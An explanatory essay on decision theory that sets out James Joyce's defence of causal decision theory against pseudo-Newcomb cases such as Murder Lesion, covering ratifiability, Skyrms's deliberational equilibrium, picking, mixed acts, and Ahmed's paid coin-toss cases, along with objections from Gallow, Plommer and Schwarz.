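# Joyce on pseudo-Newcomb problems and the dynamics of deliberation

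## What does Joyce count as a Newcomb problem, and what only resembles one?

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, which is the act you expect to bring about the best results, whatever else choosing it would indicate. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. The two usually agree, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes. Philosophers therefore test them on cases designed to make them disagree, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem.

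James M. Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends causal decision theory in "Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems", a chapter of *Newcomb's Problem*, which Arif Ahmed edited for Cambridge University Press in 2018. Joyce argues mainly against the philosophers Andy Egan, Ahmed, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, rather than the theory's traditional opponents. They described cases in which choosing an act gives you evidence that another act would have been better, and they think causal decision theory gets those cases wrong. In the review *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer summarizes the chapter as claiming that rationality requires agents to reach a certain kind of psychological equilibrium, and that causal decision theory never gives the wrong recommendation to agents who have reached it.

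According to Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Joyce thinks that authors have not been clear enough about which decision problem they mean when they discuss Newcomb's problem and its relatives. So the chapter defines a Newcomb problem, and some of the argument depends on which cases the definition excludes.

### The problem and the two formulas

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, having learnt it from the physicist William Newcomb. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. You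 know all of this.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People disagree about what to do, often with little patience for the other side. Spencer cites a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which roughly 55% of respondents took a position, and about 60% of those were two-boxers.

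To see where the disagreement comes from, let K range over *states*. A state is a way the world may be that your act cannot influence and that fixes what each act would bring about. Here there are two, the million being in the box and the box being empty. Let u(A, K) be the value of what happens if you do A in state K. Evidential decision theorists rank acts by

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

and causal decision theorists rank them by

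U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K).

The formulas differ only in the probability they use to weight each outcome. V uses your probability for the state *given that you do A*, while U uses your present, unconditional probability for the state.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment works through the example for someone who is 99% confident in the prediction. One-boxing has a much higher evidential value (V) than two-boxing. Its V is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while the V of two-boxing is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

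The predictor doesn't need to be nearly that reliable. Suppose it is right with probability r whichever way you choose. Then V(one-box) is 1,000,000r and V(two-box) is 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher V when r exceeds 0.5005. This is why Gallow can use a predictor who is right only 60% of the time, and why similar problems may arise in ordinary life. For example, voting is evidence that people like you are also voting, even though your own vote almost certainly won't change the result. Similarly, a Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence that God has already chosen to save them, but resisting has no effect on that choice.

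We can do the same with U. Let p be your probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing gets 1,000,000p. Two-boxing gets 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so the gap stays the same even if you change your mind about the million while deliberating.

Two-boxing does better in every state, which decision theorists call *dominance*. Kment adds a related argument, adapted from Nozick. If you could see into the opaque box, you would want to take both boxes whatever you saw. If you already know what a better-informed version of yourself would choose, it seems odd not to choose it.

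### Ratifiability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Newcomb's problem was an embarrassment for it. In such problems, as Jeffrey, in *Decision*, later described them, you regard your acts as mere symptoms of conditions that you would promote or prevent if you could. Jeffrey's repair, in the book's second edition of 1983, was to ask whether you would still stand by an act once you had decided on it. Acts that pass are *ratifiable*. In symbols, A is ratifiable if there is no alternative B for which

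Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

is higher than it is for A itself. The probabilities are the ones you would have on settling for A, and you use them to value every act on the menu. Strictly the supposition is that you have *decided* on A, which could differ from your actually doing it if you are the sort of person who wavers. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, a talk given in Groningen, uses the causal form of the definition: an act is ratifiable when it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that you have irrevocably chosen it.

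If you settle on one-boxing with the 99% predictor, you are 99% confident that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth 990,000 and two-boxing 991,000, so you would wish to switch, and one-boxing fails. If you settle on two-boxing, you give the million a probability of only 0.01. One-boxing is then worth 10,000 and two-boxing 11,000. You would be gloomy about your prospects but would not wish to switch, so two-boxing passes.

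Ratificationism seemed to let an evidentialist take both boxes without mentioning causes, but Jeffrey later doubted it. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, was not persuaded by Jeffrey's particular worries but argued that the ratificationist arguments that work presuppose causal decision theory. Part of the reason may be that the formula holds the probabilities of the states fixed while swapping one act for another, and the obvious justification for doing so is that the acts do not affect the states.

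Some problems have no ratifiable option. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into the debate in 1978. You can stay in Damascus tomorrow or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you are in the city where Death has an appointment with you. In the version given by Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an online reference article, Death has correctly predicted your decision rather than following you, and your decision takes you to the place of a fatal accident. Whichever city you expect to choose, you conclude that you would have been safe in the other.

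Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and Death's prediction is right 99% of the time. If you have settled on Aleppo, you are 99% sure that Death's appointment is there, so Aleppo is worth 0.01 and Damascus 0.99. If you have settled on Damascus, the values are reversed. Whichever city you settle on, the other then looks better. The evidential theory doesn't help you choose between them, since V is 0.01 for both.

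Unlike p in Newcomb's problem, your probabilities in Death in Damascus affect which option is better by U. U(Aleppo) is your probability that the appointment is in Damascus, and U(Damascus) is your probability that it is in Aleppo. Where you expect Death depends on where you expect to go, so leaning towards either city makes the other look better. This makes the decision problem *unstable*. Joyce says that in such problems you should deliberate until your beliefs and evaluations settle into equilibrium, rather than act on your first evaluation.

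### Joyce's definition

Joyce's chapter lists five conditions that a decision must meet to be a Newcomb problem. Gallow's review quotes the first and paraphrases the second. The first is that every act A open to you has an associated "type-A" brain state, and you are certain that you will do A at the later time if and only if you were in the type-A state at the earlier time. The second is that you believe the prediction is correlated with your brain state at the earlier time.

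Together, the two conditions make P(K | A) equal to P(K | type-A state). You are certain that the act and the brain state go together, so for you, learning that you will one-box is the same as learning that you were in the one-boxing state. If the predictor reads that state with 99% accuracy, then for you it also predicts the act with 99% accuracy, and you can't hope to surprise it by acting against your brain state.

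Joyce also excludes backward causation, so what you do today has no influence on what the predictor did yesterday. The content of the box is therefore a proper state, and the U formula applies as above. On Gallow's account, the conditions imply that evidential and causal decision theory recommend different acts.

The first condition is demanding, and you might wonder whether someone who believes it is still making a choice. Jeffrey eventually concluded that nobody in a Newcomb problem is, because agents in these problems have so much evidence tying their acts to the state of the world that they cannot see their choices as causes of outcomes, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce replied in the 2006 paper that your beliefs about what you are about to do are very closely tied to the immediate causes of your doing it. On this view, making up your mind creates new evidence about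 your act, which can outweigh the correlations you started with. If that reply fails, nobody in a situation that meets the 2018 definition has anything to decide.

### What makes a problem "pseudo"

A *pseudo-Newcomb problem* resembles Newcomb's problem but lacks features that Joyce takes to define Newcomb problems. The cases that Joyce defends causal decision theory against share the familiar elements of Newcomb's problem. In one that Gallow uses, adapted from Ahmed, an evil genius has put lethal poison in whichever of two vials she predicted you would choose. You must drink one, and her predictions are right 60% of the time.

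The feature missing from the vials story is most likely dominance. The left vial is better if the poison is on the right and worse if it is on the left, so which act looks better depends on your probabilities for the states, and those probabilities shift as you lean one way or the other. The missing feature is unlikely to be either of the two conditions described above, because you already have no influence on the past in this story, and you could add brain states and a prediction correlated with them without changing anything important.

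Joyce drew this contrast in the 2009 talk, though without the word "pseudo-Newcomb". Joyce noted that causal decision theorists often speak as if information about how likely you are to perform each act were always irrelevant to the decision. It is irrelevant in Newcomb cases, "where dominance rules", but it matters when an act is evidence about its own effects, as in Egan's cases, because then your opinion of what you will do affects your opinion of what the acts would cause.

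V and U can disagree in pseudo-Newcomb problems too, so disagreement between them cannot be what distinguishes genuine Newcomb problems. In Ahmed's full case, for example, you can pay a small sum to let an unpredictable coin pick your vial, and V favours paying while U does not.

Given this distinction, we can't conclude that causal decision theory is wrong about Newcomb's problem just because it looks bad in the vials case. But the simplest argument for two-boxing, that you should take the option that is better in every state, doesn't apply to the vials, where no option is better in every state. That argument therefore gives us no reason to trust U there. Causal decision theory needs a further defence in that case, which Joyce bases on deliberation.

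### Other definitions in the same book

Several of Joyce's fellow contributors use the name differently. José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if evidential and causal decision theory disagree about it, whereas Joyce derives the disagreement from his conditions. Bermúdez then argues that an ideal agent never faces such a problem. Before acting, the agent can take in all the readily available information about what the predictor foresaw, including the agent's own inclinations, and the act then provides no further evidence about the prediction. P(K | A) therefore equals P(K) for every state K, V equals U, and everyone takes both boxes. Voters and Calvinists still face their choices, but those choices aren't Newcomb problems on this definition. The reasoning is close to what Ellery Eells called the tickle defence, though Eells used it in 1982 to defend evidential decision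 theory.

Reuben Stern uses causal graphs, diagrams of what causes what, to suggest that if you think you should two-box, you should also think that the predictor may be unable to foresee your choice. A choice the predictor cannot foresee gives no evidence about what is in the box, so two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 in V as well as in U. But by Joyce's first two conditions, anyone who thinks they might choose unpredictably is not facing Newcomb's problem.

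Stern concludes that the two camps really disagree about the nature of choice. Gallow objects that predictability matters only to evidentialists, since causal decision theorists will take both boxes either way. This seems right, because the conditional probability that predictability affects appears in V but not in U.

Joyce disagrees most deeply with Huw Price and Yang Liu, because his definition excludes exactly the cases that interest them. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) starts from an example of Michael Dummett's. You discover that whenever you say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. Months pass and you can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!". Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence each time, which turns the example into a Newcomb problem, since you would be tuppence better off keeping quiet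 whatever is in the envelope.

But if we describe the regularity as your *causing* the absence of a bill, a causal decision theorist should pay. Likewise, if one-boxing causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal decision theorists should one-box, and causal and evidential decision theory do not conflict in this case.

Joyce can rule such cases out by definition, which is reasonable for the chapter's purpose. On Gallow's reading, Joyce wants to know which theory of rational choice is correct, and a case where the theories agree cannot help with that. But the definition does not answer Price and Liu's challenge. A causal decision theorist might identify causes by a test that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as whether they come before their effects, but must then explain why rational choice should always follow that test. Alternatively, the theorist could say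 that causes are whatever it would be rational to use as means, but then causation cannot settle what is rational in a disputed case.

Spencer sketches a way out for the causal decision theorist, who can say that rationality consists in maximising your expectation of an option's *actual value*, and understand actual value as the value that would result if you chose the option. Anyone who knows that two-boxing is better in every state can then infer that its actual value is higher. Spencer concedes that it is still an open question whether this causal understanding of actual value can be defended.

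## How does deliberation reach equilibrium, and why can its verdict differ from ratifiability's?

The deliberative defence of causal decision theory is older than the 2018 chapter. Joyce used it in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012) against the cases Egan published in 2007. In Joyce's version of one of these, Murder Lesion, you are aiming a gun at a despot called Alfred and care only about whether your fellow citizens end up better off. Life in your country improves if you shoot and hit him, but Alfred makes it much worse if you shoot and miss.

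In your population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of those without it can, and they always hit.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

You can't influence whether you have the lesion, so the states are having it and lacking it. U(refrain) is always 0, and U(shoot) is 10 − 40·P(lesion), so shooting is better than refraining when P(lesion) is below 0.25 and worse when it is above. Your initial P(lesion) is 0.2, so U(shoot) is 2 at the start.

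But shooting would be evidence that you have the lesion. In a group of 100 people, 24 shoot, and 16 of them have the lesion, so P(lesion | shoot) is 2/3. The other 76 refrain, and only 4 of them have the lesion, so P(lesion | refrain) is 1/19, or about 0.05.

### Egan's complaint and Joyce's reply

Egan holds that causal decision theory requires you to shoot, because 2 is more than 0, but that shooting is plainly irrational. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes Egan's argument that when you have two options, it is irrational to choose "the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". Someone who decides to shoot in Murder Lesion should expect to miss.

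Joyce agrees that you shouldn't shoot straight away, but thinks you shouldn't refrain straight away either. In his view, Egan confuses how you evaluate an act with when you may act on the evaluation. You should always evaluate acts with your current probabilities. But you should act on the result only if those probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. Joyce calls this requirement Full Information.

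Joyce compares your position to that of a blackjack player who has seen only one of her two cards. She can calculate that she has a 40% chance of holding 17 or more, and that on those odds she should ask for another card. But it would be foolish to act on that calculation when she can look at her other card first without penalty.

In Murder Lesion, your own preference is evidence you haven't yet considered. You have just worked out that shooting is the better option. If you think you are free to do what you judge best, this should make you more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. Your initial beliefs don't reflect this evidence, since they make shooting your best option but put the probability that you will shoot at only 24%.

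This reply still allows shooting in some versions of the case. Suppose a device in your brain has a 20% chance of producing the lesion at the moment of choice, whatever you prefer. Your preference for shooting is then not evidence about the lesion, and Joyce thinks you should shoot, just as you should if you knew you had no lesion but your gun misfired 20% of the time. The argument applies only when your evaluations are evidence about the states. Armendt also thinks Egan misapplies the theory, but answers without making Full Information a condition on acting.

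### Skyrms's model

Which beliefs would you have once you had taken everything into account? Joyce answers with a model that the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). You have probabilities for your own acts as well as for the states, and you deliberate in rounds:

1. Calculate U for each act, using your current probabilities for the states.
2. Calculate the *status quo*, which is the average of these values weighted by how likely you think you are to perform each act.
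3. Raise the probability of acts that are better than the status quo, and lower the probability of acts that are worse. Skyrms calls this "seeking the good".
4. Update the states to match, so that the new P(K) is the sum of P(K | A) times the new P(A) over all the acts. The conditional probabilities P(K | A) stay fixed.

Then you start again. You have reached equilibrium when another round would change nothing.

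Many rules for the third step would seek the good. In Joyce's example, the agent multiplies the probability of each act by its U divided by the U of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0. In Murder Lesion this means adding 30 to every utility, so shooting starts at 32, refraining at 30 and the status quo at 30.48. P(shoot) then rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32/30.48, or about 0.252. P(lesion) rises from 0.2 to about 0.207, and U(shoot) falls from 2 to about 1.7 on the original scale.

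Shooting still looks better, so you again become a little more confident that you will shoot. Each round closes roughly a sixth of the remaining distance to equilibrium, which is at P(shoot) = 9/28, or about 0.32. The table gives the values at several levels of confidence.

| P(shoot) | P(lesion) | U(shoot) | U(refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (settled on refraining) | 0.05 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.24 (the start) | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
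| 0.32 (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 1 (settled on shooting) | 0.67 | −16.7 | 0 |

If you had started with a 50% chance of shooting, refraining would have looked better, and you would have moved down to the same equilibrium.

Deliberation doesn't always converge. If at each step you became certain that you would perform whichever act currently looks better, your probability of shooting would jump from 0.24 to 1, where shooting is worth −16.7, then to 0, where it is worth 7.9, and so on forever. Joyce excludes such rules by requiring that an act's probability not drop to zero merely because the act is currently below average.

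Milder overreactions can also prevent convergence. According to Armendt, deliberation in Death in Damascus always converges if you adjust your beliefs continuously while seeking the good. If you adjust them in separate rounds, you may oscillate, but you can guarantee convergence by making the adjustments progressively smaller. With more than two options, some rules may have no stable equilibrium.

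In the 2009 talk, Joyce considers holding P(A | K) fixed instead of P(K | A). However inclined you feel to shoot, you then still think that people with the lesion shoot 80% of the time and people without it 10% of the time. The equilibrium P(shoot) becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 rather than 0.32. But P(lesion) is 0.25 either way, because the acts tie at that value, so the choice of which probabilities to hold fixed doesn't affect which acts are permissible.

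Joyce preferred fixing P(A | K) in the talk, but a footnote to the 2012 paper gives a good reason against it. If the payoffs were changed so that shooting was better with or without the lesion, but the 80% and the 10% stayed fixed, P(shoot) could never rise above 0.8. You would be certain that shooting was best and still think there was at least a 20% chance that you wouldn't do it. That is hard to believe about yourself while also believing that you are free to shoot.

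### Why the two tests come apart

Neither act in Murder Lesion is ratifiable, because whichever one you settle on, the other is worth more. Refraining is worth 0 either way, while shooting is worth −16.7 if you settle on shooting and 7.9 if you settle on refraining. But in equilibrium both acts are worth 0, and Joyce concludes that you may do either.

The two tests give different verdicts because they evaluate shooting with different beliefs. Ratifiability uses the beliefs you would have after deciding to shoot, when P(lesion) is 2/3. Joyce uses the beliefs you have in equilibrium, before you decide, when P(lesion) is 0.25.

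In Newcomb's problem this difference disappears. Suppose you face the 99% predictor and start out evenly split. Two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead, so you become increasingly confident that you will two-box, and P(million) falls from 0.5 towards 0.01. Your expected payoff falls from $500,500 to $11,000, so seeking the good need not improve your prospects. But two-boxing is still ahead at the end, which is also why it is ratifiable. In general, if deliberation ends with you certain of one act, your equilibrium beliefs are the beliefs you would have after deciding on it, so the act passes both tests.

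In Murder Lesion, you know that you will regret whatever you do. In *No Regrets* (2008), Arntzenius counts this as a fault in ordinary causal decision theory, holding that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Arntzenius names this principle after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing.

Joyce thinks foreseeable regret matters only if it changes how you evaluate the act now. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating an extremely hot pepper, you learn that eating it will be painful, so its expected utility drops and you shouldn't eat it. In the equilibrium of Murder Lesion, the prospect of regret doesn't lower the expected utility of shooting below that of refraining. You have a 32% chance of deciding to shoot and then valuing shooting at −16.7, and a 68% chance of deciding to refrain and then valuing shooting at 7.9. The average is 0,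 the value you already give shooting, so you would be counting the same regret twice if you also lowered that value because shooting is unratifiable.

Joyce adds that you don't know whether the regret would be *warranted*, meaning that it would still be appropriate if you knew whether you had the lesion. In equilibrium there is a 25% chance that regretting a decision to shoot would be warranted, and a 75% chance that regretting a decision to refrain would be. These balance because a 25% chance of losing 30 is as bad as a 75% chance of missing out on 10.

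This seems a good argument against treating ratifiability as a separate requirement. It is less likely to persuade people who share Egan's intuition, because the positive part of the average comes entirely from cases where you decide to refrain. They might say that those cases are irrelevant to how well shooters can expect to do. But a causal decision theorist has to value both acts with the same beliefs. If you instead evaluate shooting only with the beliefs of someone who shoots, and refraining only with the beliefs of someone who refrains, you are ranking the acts by V, as evidential decision theorists do.

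A ratifiability requirement also has its own problems. In an example that Egan credits to Anil Gupta, you can smoke a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined to choose cigars or cigarettes would do slightly better with the other and much worse with nothing. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse with either. So not smoking is the only ratifiable act. But Joyce points out that this would be a crazy reason to refrain if you have a strong urge to smoke, since you have good evidence that refraining would turn out very badly for you.

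Joyce suggests that shooting in Murder Lesion strikes so many people as wrong because refraining looks like the safe default, which makes them overcautious. He tests this with a variant in which Alfred is about to murder ten innocent people and you can save them by killing him. If you miss, Alfred will kill them and then make life in your country terrible. The payoffs are 0 for a hit, −10 for refraining and −40 for a miss, which are the original payoffs minus 10. Joyce expects people to be less comfortable with refraining here, which seems plausible, but he cites no study of how people respond to the two versions.

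The intuition against shooting also gets stronger as the correlation does. Suppose 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of people without it do. Anyone who shoots can then be more than 99% sure of disaster. Joyce accepts that shooting is still permissible in equilibrium, because anyone who refrains can be just as sure of having passed up a great opportunity. He suspects we resist this because it is hard to see shooting as a free choice when the lesion almost settles it. If it isn't a free choice, you don't have a decision to make, and the case is no objection to any theory of how to decide.

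### Picking

In equilibrium your options are tied in utility, but you still have to do one of them. Joyce says you should *pick*. The 2018 chapter, as quoted by Gallow, defines picking as a process that selects from equally good acts without being sensitive to differences in utility, which makes it "inherently arational". The 2012 paper uses the word in the same way. Its standard example is tossing a coin after irrevocably binding yourself to do one act if it lands heads and the other if it lands tails. Picking lets you avoid starving like Buridan's ass, which was stuck between two equally attractive haystacks.

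Suppose you are at the tie and start leaning towards shooting, so that P(shoot) rises to 0.5. Shooting is now worth −4.4, so you pull back. If you lean towards refraining instead, shooting starts to look better and you pull back from that too. Deliberation that responds to utility will keep returning you to equilibrium, so you have to pick without responding to these changes. The pick also has to be final, because otherwise you would start deliberating again as soon as you learned what you had picked, and you would return to the tie.

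It's not obvious that anyone can carry out an unratifiable choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what is permissible but sees two ways of carrying out such a choice, both problematic. You could keep your equilibrium beliefs until the decision is irrevocable. But if you notice your hand moving, you will surely become more confident about what you are doing, and even a small change in confidence would make you prefer the other act. Alternatively, you could go through with your choice even though you now think it is the worse one, but it is unclear why a rational person would do so. Gallow objects instead that your picks are themselves correlated with bad outcomes.

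You can be free to pick either act and still be drawn more strongly to one. In the 2009 talk, Joyce interprets the equilibrium probabilities as the strength of your motivation for each act. With the 2012 numbers, you would lean towards refraining by 0.68 to 0.32. Joyce thinks your reasons can make you lean this way without being strong enough to make shooting irrational. This partly accommodates Egan's intuition, although two people who reach the same equilibrium may still pick differently without either making a mistake.

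### Mixed acts

Picking is easy to confuse with choosing a *mixed act*, partly because you can use a coin for either. A mixed act is a further option, in which you let a random process make you shoot with some probability p, and you can compare its expected utility with those of shooting and refraining. Picking is only a way of settling on one of the acts that are tied.

Arntzenius relies on what he calls mixed decisions to avoid regret. A rational person deliberates to equilibrium and then makes the mixed decision that matches their probabilities. In Murder Lesion, that decision gives shooting a probability of 9/28. Making it doesn't change their beliefs, so they have no reason to wish they had decided differently. Arntzenius tentatively holds that making a mixed decision is just having certain degrees of belief about your acts when you finish deliberating. He doesn't think we have a randomising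 device in our heads. If mixed decisions are degrees of belief, decision theory would evaluate those beliefs rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd.

Joyce gives several reasons in the 2009 talk not to rely on mixed acts. Someone could penalise you for randomising. You might be able to ignore the randomiser's result, and the statistics about who shoots may already include people who tried to use one. If the randomiser is independent of the lesion, choosing it leaves P(lesion) unchanged, so the mixed act is worth less than the better of shooting and refraining unless the two are already tied. When they are tied, the mixed act has the same value as every other option in the 2012 paper. Joyce allows that it may be a natural way to pick, but sees no other reason to prefer it.

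Plommer objects that even this equal value depends on a mistake. Arntzenius takes the value of a mixed act to be the average of the values of the acts it mixes, and Joyce appears to do the same. To see how this can fail, suppose an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. A bet on either species for Tim is fair. Now suppose you bet on "dog" if Tom turns out to be a cat, and on "cat" if he turns out to be a dog. You are certain to lose, because brothers are the same species, although each bet is fair on its own.

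The same thing happens if a predictor can foresee your randomiser's result. In one of Plommer's examples, a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes, A and B, you won't open. You get an extra $10 for opening A. In equilibrium your probability of opening A is 11/20, and each box is worth $55. But if you randomise with those odds, you are certain to miss the $100, so the mixed act is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50, and you would rather open either box outright. If the predictor can foresee only the odds you choose, not the result, Plommer agrees that the mixed act works as Arntzenius hoped.

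In Murder Lesion, suppose that shooting because of a randomiser is just as strong evidence of the lesion as shooting in the ordinary way. The mixed act is then worth 9/28 × (−16.7), or about −5.4, while shooting and refraining are each worth 0. So Joyce was wrong to say that every mixture is permissible, at least in this version of the case. This is a fairly minor problem for his view, since both of the original acts are still permissible. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wanted to require ratifiable acts, because the mixed act was their only remaining candidate.

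A similar problem may affect Skyrms's model, which values being undecided as an average of the acts you are undecided between. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers a version of Death in Damascus in which Death can foresee how your indecision will be resolved. If dying is worth −10 and surviving 0, the model gives being evenly undecided between the cities a value of −5. But you are certain to die, so Schwarz argues that the value should be −10. Either city then looks better than staying undecided, and there is no equilibrium. Gallow replied in the comments that if indecision isn't one of your options, there is always an equilibrium, which here gives each city a probability of 1/2.

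Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a separate option but thought that its bad consequences should still count. Suppose Death's predictions are right only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill you immediately if you finish deliberating without knowing where you will go. It seems better to just pick one of the cities, which gives you a 40% chance of surviving, than to deliberate until you reach an equilibrium where you are still undecided and certain to die.

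## Should you pay for a coin toss that a predictor cannot foresee?

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a third option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, you can let a coin decide whether you go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus. Death can foresee whether you will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. If you choose a city yourself, you will almost certainly die there, whereas the coin gives you an even chance of surviving. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should pay, and proves that causal decision theory never recommends it. In *On Dicing with Death* (2018), Lu accepts the proof but denies that you should pay.

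The vial case in Gallow's review has the same structure, except that the predictor is right only 60% of the time. She is an evil genius who poisons the vial she expects you to choose. You can pay a fee c to have a coin choose your vial. If she predicted that you would pay, she tossed a coin of her own to decide which vial to poison. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let q be your probability that the poison is in the left vial.

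| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Left vial | 1 − q | 0.4 |
| Right vial | q | 0.4 |
| Coin | 0.5 − c | 0.5 − c |

Since q and 1 − q add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the vials always has a higher U than the coin. If the coin were free, it could at best tie. But paying has the higher V whenever c is below 0.1, the amount the coin adds to your chance of survival.

Deliberating doesn't make the coin more attractive. Leaning towards either vial makes the other look better, so you end up evenly split between them and certain that you won't pay. Each vial is then worth 0.5, and Joyce says you should pick one. But 60% of the people who pick one will die, compared with 50% of those who pay for the coin.

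Paying isn't ratifiable either. Once you have decided to pay for the toss, you think the poison is equally likely to be in either vial, so you could drink one straight away and save the fee. Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* describes a more extreme case, in which you lose your arms if you toss the coin. If you are fairly sure that you will toss it, going straight to Aleppo seems clearly better, since it gives you a fair chance of surviving with your arms.

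### Joyce's case against paying

Ahmed's later paper *Frustration and Delay* quotes Joyce's main argument from the 2018 chapter. In equilibrium, you are 50% confident that the left vial guarantees your survival and 50% confident that it guarantees your death. With the coin, you are certain that you have a 50% chance of surviving. Unless you particularly dislike unknown odds, you should find these gambles equally good. Paying for the coin would therefore be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

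Joyce also explains why paying seems right. He contrasts the original three-way choice between the coin, the left vial and the right vial with a two-stage choice, in which you first decide whether to pay and choose a vial later if you don't. In the two-stage choice, causal decision theory does imply that you should pay if the fee is small enough.

When you decide whether to pay for the coin toss, you can't yet drink either vial. You can only predict what you will do later, and Joyce holds that causal decision theory "assesses future acts using their current news values", as it does with anything else you don't currently control. You know that there is a 60% chance that you will pick the poisoned vial, whichever side it is on. Declining the coin gives you a survival chance of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, while tossing it gives you 0.5, so you should pay whenever c is below 0.1.

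| | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way choice | 0.5 − c | 0.5 (either vial) |
| Two-stage choice | 0.5 − c | 0.4 (a later pick) |

Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the three-way choice are confusing it with the two-stage choice. The two are easy to confuse, but if confusion were the whole explanation, you would expect the urge to pay to disappear once someone had explained the difference.

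### Gallow's objection

Gallow isn't sure about Joyce's diagnosis, but is more interested in why the two choices should get different answers at all. The coin has the same effects in both. If you don't pay, in both cases you will deliberate until the vials are tied and then pick one, with a 60% chance of picking the poison.

Under causal decision theory, that 60% counts against not paying in the two-stage choice but not in the three-way choice, where the left vial and the right vial are separate options and "pick a vial" isn't one. The vial you will pick has a 60% chance of being poisonous and the other has a 40% chance, but you don't know which one you will pick, so you give each a 50% chance.

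Gallow grants that in the two-stage choice your deliberation ends with a choice, to pay so that you won't have to pick later, while in the three-way choice you finish deliberating before you have chosen anything. But Gallow can't see why this difference should matter. While you are deliberating rationally, the pick is still in the future, and in both cases you know that it is correlated with death. It is hard to make sense of the advice that you may pick, since either vial is permissible, but should never choose to put yourself in a position to pick.

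The best reply available to Joyce relies on control. The principle about future acts is Joyce's own, but the chapter appeared before Gallow's review and does not apply it to this objection. In the three-way choice, you can drink the left vial now. Since the choice is up to you, it would be odd to predict which vial you will drink and then count that prediction against your options. Evidential decision theory treats present acts this way. In the two-stage choice, you don't yet control which vial you drink, so you can only predict it.

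I think this reply explains the difference, but it is less convincing if picking is a process you start and then wait for. Joyce's standard example of picking was a binding coin toss. If the genius can foresee your own coin, tossing it gives you a 40% chance of survival, so you would do better to pay for the unforeseeable one. If she can't foresee it, you already have an unforeseeable coin for free, and Ahmed's example no longer works. So Joyce needs picking to be something you do directly, even though it doesn't respond to your reasons.

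*Frustration and Delay* gives another reason to be uneasy about the principle. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. You can take box A now, take box B now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. Experimenters have already used a brain scan to predict which box you will take, now or later, and have put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect which box you will take, and it gives you no evidence about where the million is.

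Under causal decision theory, you should decline the $1,000, even though it seems obvious that you should accept. Suppose the scan is right 99% of the time. The U values of taking A now and taking B now add up to 1,000,000, so at least one is 500,000 or more. Accepting the $1,000 is worth only 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000, because you would then choose a box later and probably choose wrong. Under the theory, you should decline whenever the scan is more than 50.1% accurate.

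Joyce's remark about paying for what you already have doesn't help here. If you are evenly split about where the million is, accepting the $1,000 won't change that, and each box will still look like an even chance of a million. By Joyce's own standard, refusing means giving up $1,000 for a gamble you could have had anyway. The appeal to control explains this verdict as well as the one about the vials, which makes it more awkward to rely on as a defence.

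### Could anyone foresee your pick?

Another way to defend causal decision theory is to question the predictor. In equilibrium, you can't tell which option you will pick. Lu asks how Death could know your choice without also knowing how the coin will land. Death might extrapolate from your past behaviour, but you have never been in this situation before. Death might instead simulate your deliberation, but the simulation would stop at the same tie you reach.

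If Death can't foresee your pick, choosing for yourself works as well as tossing the coin and costs nothing. Schwarz's post notes that, in this version, causal decision theorists do better on average than evidential decision theorists who pay the fee.

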